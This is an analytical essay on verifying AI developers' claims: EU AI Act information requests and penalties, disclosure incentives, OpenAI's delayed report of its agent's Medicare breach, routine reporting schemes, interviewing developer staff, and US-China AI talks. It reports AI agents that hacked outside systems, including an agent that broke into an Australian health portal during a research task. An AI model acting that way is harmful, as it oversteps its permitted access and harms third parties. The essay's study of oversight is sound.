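If the fines for a breach and for lying about it are equal, the chance of detection must be at least 50% to deter a lie. Article 101 puts breaking the Act and answering falsely under the same ceiling, and leaves it unclear whether a company that did both could pay more than that. If the breach alone would bring the maximum fine, a lie might add nothing. A regulator can lower the chance of detection it needs by reducing fines for companies that confess. With a fine of €50 million for an admitted breach and another €450 million for lying about it, a 10% chance would be enough.

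Some companies may fear other sanctions more than the fine. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Any of these measures could cost a developer with many European customers more than €600 million.

### How the Commission can question a developer

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can begin with an optional step that the Act calls a structured dialogue. Companies may also talk to the Commission without one. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

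The European Commission can then send a formal request for information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up and anything else it needs to assess whether they comply.

That last condition restricts what the Commission can ask. The AI Act sets no cap on training compute, so the Commission could ask "Do you plan to train a model larger than the agreed limit this year?" only if it connected the question to a duty the company already has, such as assessing and reducing the risks of its most powerful models.

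People authorised to represent the company must supply the answer. Lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. This partly addresses the problem of the spokeswoman who does not know about a secret training run, because the Commission could fine her employer if it negligently let her answer without checking.

If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can examine the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators may get the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot see which tests they run and tailor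 its explanations to them. However, this is access to the model, and its weights do not show what the developer plans to train next year.

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which must also be correct and complete. It has five years from the offence to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information. A former employee or a leaked document could therefore expose a developer's lie years after it succeeded, which should raise the developer's estimate of *q*.

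### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

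Nearly all of this concerns what developers do now, and none of the questions Virkkunen described is about what a company will build next. Much of it is easy to test. For example, an evaluator knows what access it received and can contradict a developer that exaggerates it.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and it is not obvious what a company risks by ignoring one. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company need not answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems, but can be fined for answering it falsely. For general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. However, Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another request if a company doesn't reply, and that the company risks a fine for not replying only after that. A developer with something to hide might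 therefore say nothing at first, since a lie exposes it to a fine immediately, while the main consequence of silence is lost time.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects, so these may be the August requests.

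Little is publicly known about the replies. In October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not give details of the information that companies had handed over, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The Commission may have learned a good deal, but outsiders can't tell whether the threat of a fine produced better answers than the Future of Life Institute got by email.

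Some EU lawmakers argue that the Act does not cover research and testing, when the recent hacks took place. Regnier says the Commission can enforce it from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the lawmakers are right, a company could reply that the Commission has no power to ask about an unreleased model, even though the answers would reveal the most about the company's plans.

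The Commission may also struggle to catch false answers. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and it took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, after American export control orders. European law allows fines for refusing access, but a company may be unable to comply if its own government forbids it. A confidential tool for whistleblowers could help, and the Commission launched one in July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

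### What silence can reveal

Companies sometimes have a reason to answer even when they would not be fined for staying silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why this is so when respondents can prove the truth and cannot lie.

Suppose a regulator asks developers how well they protect their models from theft, and each developer's security is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Each developer can prove its level or stay silent, and wants the regulator to rate its security as highly as possible. If they all stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would do better to prove its level. The average among the rest would then be 0.25, which gives those above 0.25 a reason to prove theirs too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible security gains nothing by answering,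 so the regulator can infer that a silent developer's security is that bad.

The conclusion weakens once disclosure costs something, for example because the proof reveals a trade secret. Call the cost *c*, measured on the same scale. If developers below some level *t* stay silent, the regulator will assume that a silent developer is at *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two choices:

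*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

With a cost of 0.1, only the fifth of developers with the worst security stay silent, so silence is a bad sign. With a cost of 0.3, 60% stay silent, including many with reasonable security. At 0.5 or more, all developers stay silent, so silence doesn't distinguish those with good security from those with bad security.

A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose half the developers have never measured their security and so have no results to disclose, and that disclosure is free for the others. In equilibrium, the regulator will estimate a silent developer's security at about 0.41, not far below the overall average. Developers that measured their security and found it to be below 0.41 can then stay silent, because the regulator can't distinguish them from those that never measured it. This rewards a developer for not investigating,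 so a duty to answer works better when the law also requires the company to find out.

A regulator must also notice when a developer fails to answer. It can tell when a questionnaire goes unanswered, but not when a developer fails to report an incident that nobody else suspects.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting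 security flaws.

Before OpenAI carried out the review, it may have been silent only because it did not know. For the 29 days after 12 August, people in the company had information that the government lacked.

In early September, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. If Kwon is right, Marles would have gained nothing by asking Altman whether an OpenAI agent had broken into any Australian system. Altman could have sincerely said no, and his seniority would have made the false answer more convincing. Marles would have done better to ask the company to check with its security team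 and reply in writing.

Kwon gave evidence in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so the committee heard about what he had known from someone else. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he thought staff had seen the matter as a technical one to raise with technical counterparts. He also said the company had been trying to work out a standard for when to tell people.

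These answers are useful to anyone writing a reporting law because they identify a gap that a deadline could close. They also explain motives, which the committee could not check at the time. The nearly 100 pages of government messages released on 23 November can show when the email arrived and who read it, but not why OpenAI waited to send it.

Kwon's most important answer may have been his agreement that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Questioning at the hearing brought out who had known and why they had waited, but only after the company had revealed the breach.

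The committee also obtained statements that later evidence could contradict. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems after reviewing hundreds of millions of transcripts. Mentioning the review makes his denial more informative than "none that we know of". If such a review would find a real breach 80% of the time, an honest company with a breach in its records would miss it one time in five, while a company that had not looked would miss it every time. When a company says it has found nothing, questioners should ask how it searched and what the search would have missed.

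OpenAI seems to have changed its behaviour under criticism, as it reported a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Until such a law exists, they largely decide for themselves whether to report, and the Medicare case suggests that even a company that does report a breach may take weeks to do so.

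### Why false answers about plans are harder to punish

If a developer gave a false answer about its security, the AI Office could in principle prove it by sending someone to inspect. A false answer about plans is harder to prove, because a company that says in January that it has no plans for an oversized training run and starts one in September may have changed its mind. To fine the company for its answer, the Commission would have to show that the company had already decided on the run in January or was negligent in denying it.

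In the deterrence condition, this lowers *q*. Suppose the chance of proving a lie is 30% for a question about current security and 5% for a question about plans. The company with a €20 billion turnover then faces an expected penalty of up to €180 million for a lie about its security but only €30 million for a lie about its plans. Raising the ceiling sixfold, to 18% of turnover, would make up the difference, but legislators are unlikely to accept that.

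A duty to update is more practical. The regulator could ask for the plan in January and require the company to report any change within, say, 14 days of deciding on it, and always before the run begins. An unreported run in September would be an offence whatever the company had intended in January. The regulator would no longer have to prove what anyone was thinking, since it could compare the run's start date with the date of the notice.

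A regulator could also ask for documents that existed before the question, such as budgets, chip orders and board papers. A company can easily draft a reassuring reply, but altering an old budget is riskier because suppliers and former staff may have copies or remember the figures.

EU law also provides a way to hold a company to its plans. A provider can offer commitments to the Commission, which may make them binding. If the provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen a case it had closed. For example, a company that says "We do not plan to release this model before an outside test" may change its mind. Once the Commission has made that commitment binding, the company would face consequences for releasing the model before the test.

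Heavy penalties for answers about plans would also encourage vague answers. Lawyers would advise their clients to reply that they have "no current plans" and that all plans may change, which is nearly always true and gives the regulator almost no information. A duty to update answers partly avoids this problem, because a company that reports a change on time has no reason to fear having given a specific answer earlier.

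### Regular reports to governments

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models report routinely to governments. Routine questions reveal less about the questioner's suspicions than questions asked after an incident, and they also reach companies that nobody suspects. The reports would cover current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data and training techniques, and the behaviour that training is meant to reward. Developers would also describe how they expect people to use each model, the dangerous abilities they have found, and their safety incidents and near misses.

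An obvious objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets, since a rival would pay a great deal to read about an upcoming training run. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send information about development only to governments. They would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that also contribute. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, because a new method of controlling a model may also make it more capable. Governments can leak information too, so a developer has to trust the recipient's security as well as its discretion.

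Answering honestly whether a company's agents have ever behaved in a particular way can be expensive. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of possible incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. That review was exceptional, and describing a planned run would cost far less because the developer must write a plan anyway. A small developer may lack the means to answer, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could help.

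Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them in court, and a duty to disclose test results may lead some of them to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. This would lower *A* in the deterrence condition, which is what a company loses by admitting a problem, and so give companies more reason to be honest. The protection would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a serious breach by reporting it.

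Developers could still file false reports under any of these arrangements. Kolt and colleagues propose that the law punish deliberate or negligent misreporting, and that approved auditors help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a bond in advance and recover it in instalments as they take part in good faith. A bond has an advantage over a fine because the developer has already paid the money, though somebody still has to decide what counts as good faith.

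President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the US government about their work on certain powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain, which would have let a reluctant developer disclose little. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In October 2026 The Straits Times reported that no American system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they discovered, although members of Congress had introduced a bill that would.

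Governments must also be able to use what they receive. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence and secure handling among the qualities a recipient needs, and Australia's experience supports this. OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

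## Interviewing the people who build AI systems

As the Medicare breach suggests, a chief executive may not know what the company's staff know. A questioner who hears only from the chief executive, or reads only a reply that lawyers drafted, learns only what those people know and are willing to say. Inspectors could instead question the engineers, managers and technicians who do the work.

### Why ask the staff

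A secret is harder to keep when more people have to keep it. A leader who lies about a training run has to remember only their own story, but the run needs people to order chips, write code, keep the machines working and pay the bills. If inspectors can question any of these people, all of them must give the same false account, even on details they didn't think to agree on beforehand. Baker and colleagues rely on this difficulty in their proposals for interviews and whistleblowing.

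To show how many people a large project involves, they counted the names that developers had listed as contributors to three well-known models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers define "contributor" differently, so the table does not show that Gemini took four times as many people as GPT-4. The lists probably also leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data centre builders and suppliers' staff, and the GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure. But many of the people listed may have known little about the project as a whole. Someone who cleaned training data would not necessarily know how much compute the final run used. These projects were also not secret, and a developer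 with something to hide would try to involve fewer people.

Hiding from other kinds of inspection can require letting more people in on the secret. A government might put a data centre underwater to conceal it from satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might then have to hire one of the few companies that have built one. Secretly altering a chip's design would be difficult for a similar reason. A person with hardware manufacturing experience told them that such a change normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval.

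Interviews can also cover subjects that instruments cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart note that many technical methods can check only narrow claims about a model, while an interviewer can ask whether a company is following a loosely worded safety commitment. Interviewers can ask about plans too. If a developer intends to exceed the agreed limit in the autumn, an engineer may already be adapting code for a larger cluster in March, and a procurement officer may be reserving electricity. Neither has broken any rule yet, but both know something about the plan that the chief executive could conceal by denying it.

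### What researchers have proposed

Scher and Thiergart propose that countries in an AI treaty agree to let international inspectors interview people who work on AI development about compliance. The interviews would take place in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. They rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year, since it needs no new technology. They assume that governments already want an agreement badly enough to accept intrusive checks, so their estimate excludes the time needed to reach that point, which may be the slowest part of the process.

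*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes interviews as part of an inspection of the developer's premises. Inspectors would also review code and check whether the developer was testing its models properly. The interviews would be semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares a list of topics but can pursue an unexpected answer.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a domestic American version, in which a government agency would regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. The agency would ask about the most impressive and most worrying abilities of the developers' models, how much AI is speeding up their own research, and their safety plans and culture. Auditors already conduct interviews about safety and security in the nuclear and aviation industries.

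These monthly interviews are mainly meant to give early warning. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company is about to publish the weights of a powerful model. Some of its scientists doubt that the safeguards will stop people from using it to make biological weapons, but the executives side with colleagues who are less worried. If a regulator wrote to the company, the reply would probably give the executives' sincere view. An interviewer who spoke to several scientists would learn that they disagreed with one another.

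Formal reporting rules, such as those in President Biden's executive order, can miss such concerns. Wasil and Smith point out that a researcher might notice a dangerous ability without running a formal safety test, and then the company would have had no duty to report it. The government could therefore remain unaware of the ability even if no one lied.

Interviewers may find it hard to get early warnings and detect cheating in the same interview. A researcher who sees the interviewer as a fellow expert may speculate freely about what the next model will do, but will be much more careful if a stray remark could lead to a fine for their employer. An agency that wanted both kinds of information could use separate interviewers and promise not to punish companies for concerns raised in the monthly early-warning conversations. That promise would be hard to keep if someone described a serious breach.

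Some developers already interview their own staff about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip company NVIDIA as saying that interviews with its engineering teams reveal "early warning signs of risks" and developers' intuitive understanding of their models. This suggests that engineers know useful things that do not appear in test results, but not that they would share them with a government.

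AI researchers talk to outsiders under some conditions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. The participants included at least seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such a company. The interviewers first explained how they would keep participants anonymous, then asked them what they expected from the automation of AI research, how companies might respond and what limits governments should set. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for a similar study, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Such interviews collect the opinions of volunteers, who may speak much less freely about whether their employer is breaking a treaty.

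### How interviews differ from whistleblowing

An interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, may reveal a violation unintentionally, for example by contradicting a colleague. This affects what each method can offer and how much verifiers can infer when it turns up nothing.

Some laws reward whistleblowers. Wasil and Reed's paper describes three people who in 2016 exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an American investment firm. The firm paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Inspectors could not safely pay interviewees for incriminating answers in the same way, because some would invent them. Baker and colleagues see this danger even with whistleblowers, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

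But whistleblowing depends on someone having the information, the courage and a way to make contact. In another scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness*, employees who fear that their company's new system threatens national security say nothing, because they do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hostile government could also block whistleblowers' messages. Baker and colleagues warn that the usual tools for private communication online were not designed for people under video surveillance or for secretly compromised computers.

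Regular interviews partly solve this problem by giving everyone an innocent reason to meet an inspector. If a developer has to send many employees every few months, meeting an inspector doesn't suggest disloyalty, and anyone who wants to report something can do it then. Wasil and colleagues recommend interviews for this purpose. The two methods therefore overlap, since an employee who came only because it was their turn may decide during the interview to report something.

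Silence is also easier to interpret after interviews. If nobody has called a whistleblowing hotline, there may be nothing to report, or the staff may be frightened or unaware that the hotline exists. Inspectors who have interviewed 30 engineers and heard nothing worrying at least know whom they asked and what they asked.

How to protect interviewees needs more thought. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers, but for interviewees they propose only privacy and safety in general terms. An engineer who lets a secret slip in an interview could face the same punishment as one who revealed it deliberately, and would have had no chance to prepare by moving their family abroad.

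### How a round of interviews might work

Suppose two rival governments have agreed on a limit for training compute. A developer has 287 people working on its largest model, the same number listed for GPT-4. It has declared that it has done no training run above the limit and plans none. Inspectors arrive to interview its staff.

Inspectors first have to decide whom to interview. The developer supplies a list of staff, but could leave out the people who know most or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with scientific publications and social media, and checking whether the number of people in each role is plausible. Inspectors can also test whether someone introduced as a training engineer has the knowledge the job requires. If the list is false, anyone who notices might also reveal the deception.

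The best people to interview depend on what the developer might be hiding. This table adapts Baker and colleagues' analysis:

| Possible violation | Staff who may know about it |
|---|---|
| False description of a declared training run | Researchers and engineers on that run, and the managers who ordered the false description |
| Secret run in a known data centre | Engineers on the secret run or on a project altered to conceal it, and staff who manage the computing cluster |
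| Hidden data centre | Builders, maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

To find out about a training run that has not begun, inspectors would also interview people who prepare budgets, negotiate for electricity or assign researchers to future projects. They cannot interview everyone at the largest suppliers, because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business each have around 100,000 employees.

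Both governments then have to agree on the scope of the interviews. Inspectors might be allowed to ask about the dates, size and purpose of a run, but not about the training method that makes the developer's models better than its competitors'. Baker and colleagues also propose that the parties agree on what inspectors may tell an employee. The developer could later ask its staff whether the inspectors kept to the agreement or pressed them for trade secrets.

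A fixed list of questions would make the interviews easy to police, but it would also let the developer rehearse its answers. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on the topics and leave the wording open. A group can easily prepare an answer to "Did you train a model above the limit?", but it is harder to prepare for questions about which jobs failed in March, who approved the extra chips and who the night shift called when the cooling broke down.

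Inspectors interview people one at a time, in a building they have secured near the developer's offices. No manager or company lawyer sits in, because the Iraqi scientists spoke less candidly with minders present. Baker and colleagues recommend giving everyone a visit of the same length, because a two-hour interview among twenty-minute ones would identify the person who talked. Inspectors should also interview coworkers before they have much time to compare notes.

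An inspector who has a log showing heavy use of a cluster in March should ask an engineer what the cluster was doing that month before showing them the log. A dishonest engineer who sees the log first can invent an explanation to fit it. An honest engineer may well have forgotten, so the inspector should give little weight to a poor memory and much more to a confident account that the log contradicts.

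The next step is to compare accounts, because an employee who knows of no violation may still know a fact that conflicts with the developer's declaration. Baker and colleagues describe a fairly simple way to find such facts without revealing secrets to the inspectors. The developer puts its detailed declaration on a computer, and the employee reads the parts about their own work. One representative from each side watches the employee, but neither can see the screen. The inspectors also take a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. They can compare this with the hash of the declaration they received elsewhere, to check that the developer did not give its staff a more truthful version.

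Suppose the declaration gives a run's length as three weeks, but an engineer remembers working on it for eight. Inspectors then have a reason to interview the engineer again, ask someone else who should know, and request the records for that run. Many discrepancies will have ordinary explanations. The engineer may have included the weeks of preparation, or confused two projects with similar names.

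A developer's government would probably prefer to have inspectors from an international body conduct the interviews, because a rival government's officials may want to steal technology or recruit spies. But an international body could take longer to set up, and it would lack the intelligence that a major power can use to choose its questions. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to do the interviewing.

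### The chance that somebody talks

If *n* insiders each have an independent chance *p* of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20 insiders know a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it in an interview, the chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore about 64%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why interviewing a large staff is appealing even when any single interview is unlikely to succeed.

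By the same arithmetic, interviewing more people makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the developer is innocent, inspectors interview all 287 people, and each has a 1% chance of saying something that wrongly looks like evidence of a violation, perhaps by mixing up two dates. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%, and inspectors should expect about three false alarms.

An alarm on its own is therefore almost no evidence of a violation. If 20 of the 287 are insiders to a real violation and the other 267 are honest but fallible, the chance of at least one alarm is nearly 98%. With no violation it is 94%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.03. An alarm would raise a questioner's suspicion from 40% to about 41%.

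Following up on alarms can make the method useful. Suppose inspectors check every alarm against records, and the check clears 99% of the false alarms while confirming 80% of the real disclosures. An innocent developer now has less than a 3% chance of facing a confirmed alarm, while a guilty one has a 57% chance, making the guilty developer about 20 times as likely to face one. A confirmed alarm would therefore raise the questioner's suspicion from 40% to 93%. If no alarm is confirmed, suspicion falls to about 23%. Most of this improvement comes from the records, but without the interviews inspectors might not have known which records to examine.

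If inspectors can interview only 30 of the 287 staff and choose them at random, they will meet about two of the 20 insiders on average, and the chance that an insider reveals the violation drops from 64% to about 10%. They would do better to choose the 30 by role, using a table like the one above, and add a few random names so that the developer cannot predict the whole list.

### When everyone tells the same story

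The 64% figure assumes that each insider's chance of talking is independent of the others', which is rarely true in a concealed project. Managers may have told all 20 what to say, the same lawyer may have rehearsed them, and they may all fear the same security service, so if one insider sticks to the story, the rest probably will too.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the shared story contains a serious flaw. If it does, each insider has a 20% chance of revealing the violation, and if it does not, nobody reveals it. Each insider still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 20 reveals the violation is now only about 25%. In the extreme case, where either all 20 reveal it or none do, that chance is 5%, so interviewing 20 people is no better than interviewing one.

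However, coordinating staff accounts can make deception easier to detect. Somebody must organise the rehearsals, which creates more witnesses and more evidence to hide. Accounts that match too neatly can also be suspicious, since honest colleagues usually disagree about small things. But honest staff may also use identical phrases if the company's lawyers have briefed them, so inspectors should be careful about treating matching accounts as a sign of deception. Asking each person who briefed them, and when, may help inspectors distinguish legal briefing from a rehearsed false account.

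Honest mistakes can also have a common cause. If "training run" is ambiguous, 40 engineers may all describe a legitimate series of experiments as one large run. Their answers may look like 40 separate signs of a violation, but they count as a single piece of evidence because they all come from the same badly worded question. The inspectors should reword the question before they accuse anyone.

### Could inspectors detect the lies themselves?

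Baker and colleagues think interviews might be relatively robust if inspectors had more reliable lie-detection technology than exists today. Because such technology could be abused, they do not recommend developing it and left it off their list of research priorities.

Even a much better lie detector would be hard to use on a large staff. Suppose it caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 20% of honest people. In the guilty company, with 20 liars among 287 staff, it would flag about 16 liars and 53 honest people. In an innocent company of the same size, it would flag about 57 honest people. Inspectors who saw 69 flags instead of 57 would have some reason for suspicion, but they would not know which 16 people to question again. Software that judged faces, voices or transcripts would have the same problem unless it very rarely flagged honest people.

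A reliable detector could be abused. A government could use it on political opponents, and a company could use it to find employees who were considering whistleblowing. A technology developed to strengthen interviews could therefore destroy whistleblowing, the other main way for staff to expose a violation.

Inspectors can test what interviewees say against other evidence. An engineer's nervousness is hard to interpret, because the engineer may be hiding a training run or may just be afraid of losing their job. A claim that a cluster was idle in March is much easier to assess, because inspectors can compare it with a colleague's account or an electricity bill.

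### Fear and trade secrets

A private interview protects an employee only until inspectors act on what they heard. If only six people knew that a run had continued over a particular weekend, and inspectors ask for that weekend's logs, the developer can narrow the source to those six. Inspectors could help hide the source by asking for several months of logs or by waiting until another witness mentions the same run, but either would slow the investigation.

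Like the Iraqi scientists, an engineer from an authoritarian country has to go home after the interview. An international body can provide a safe room for the interview, but it cannot easily protect the engineer's parents. In a democracy, the engineer is more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit, which a law could do more to prevent. In either country, frightened staff may answer as briefly as possible, which makes honest people look evasive and gives inspectors less to compare.

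Developers also have reasonable fears about interviews, because their engineers know valuable methods and a skilled interviewer could learn a good deal from an apparently harmless answer. Baker and colleagues would let employees disclose very little information, and would forbid them to hand over models, data or code except through technology designed to keep these confidential.

Limiting inspectors to questions with few possible answers protects secrets but makes lies harder to detect. Two liars who guess at random will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only one time in ten on a question with ten possible answers. An employee who checks a declaration on a computer can partly solve this problem, because they can compare the declaration with everything they know and tell the inspectors only whether it is correct. But this works only if the employee is willing to report a false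 declaration.

### When there are fewer people to ask

A developer that expects interviews can limit how many people know about a violation. Wasil and Reed's paper lists secrecy and a small organisation as ways to defeat whistleblowing, and suggests that a developer might evade inspections by doing the work in an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. If 20 insiders each have a 5% chance of revealing the violation, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With only five insiders, that chance falls to 23%. If the developer has picked the five for their loyalty and each has only a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 5%.

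Some violations require rare skills, so inspectors could interview the people who have them. A developer that wanted to tamper with monitoring equipment inside its chips would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in this field, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and speak to them without relying on the developer's staff list.

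Automation could reduce the number of insiders even if a project makes no special effort at secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that AI models are increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research, so a project may need fewer human engineers. They expect that leaders, data centre workers and people who oversee AI systems in use would remain even if AI could do all of the engineering. These people would be less useful witnesses than engineers. A maintenance worker can tell that the chips are busy but may not know what they are being used for, while an executive, who may know the whole plan, has the most to lose by revealing it.

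The remaining researchers may also understand less of the work. In the loss-of-control scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, AI systems run thousands of experiments, and fewer and fewer of the company's researchers understand them. An inspector who asked these researchers what the company was training might get an honest but badly incomplete answer. The inspector should therefore also ask how they know what they are describing, and whether they wrote the code, reviewed it or only read an AI-generated summary.

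Inspectors need to know how far a developer has automated its work before they can judge how much weight to give its staff's denials. If a large run still takes 200 people, a consistent denial from 30 well-chosen engineers is fairly reassuring. If it takes ten, inspectors may not have interviewed any of them. Wasil and colleagues propose asking how much AI is speeding up research, and the answer would help inspectors plan the interviews as well as spot danger. The American think tank IFP recommends that developers publish information about trends in the automation of AI research, and that Congress pass laws on transparency and whistleblower protection in this area. Inspectors could compare the published figures with what engineers tell them.

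Records of what the AI systems did could replace some of the lost testimony. Scher and Thiergart suggest logging the activities of AI systems that help develop new algorithms and giving a trusted inspector access to the logs. They think this could take one to five years to develop, with the longer estimates for versions that are hard to evade. Threats to an engineer's family, which could prevent the engineer from testifying, wouldn't affect the logs, but a developer can delete them or run a system that keeps none.

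Baker and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could skip or undo this training, but someone would have to decide to do so, and inspectors could interview that person and anyone who helped.

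## What the United States and China can learn by asking each other about AI

Inspectors can interview engineers in another country only if its government lets them in, and the United States and China have not agreed to allow such interviews. So far, their officials can ask each other questions in talks, and the two countries plan to set up a separate channel for dealing with AI incidents.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

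American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. But later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

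Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described its purpose differently. A Chinese spokesman, quoted in People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), wanted the two countries to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke more narrowly of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

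After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both accounts, the main points are a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

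The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Before the summit, Trump had also written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi instead called for keeping AI under human control. Anyone who wants to know China's intentions should therefore rely on statements from Beijing itself, and written statements are preferable.

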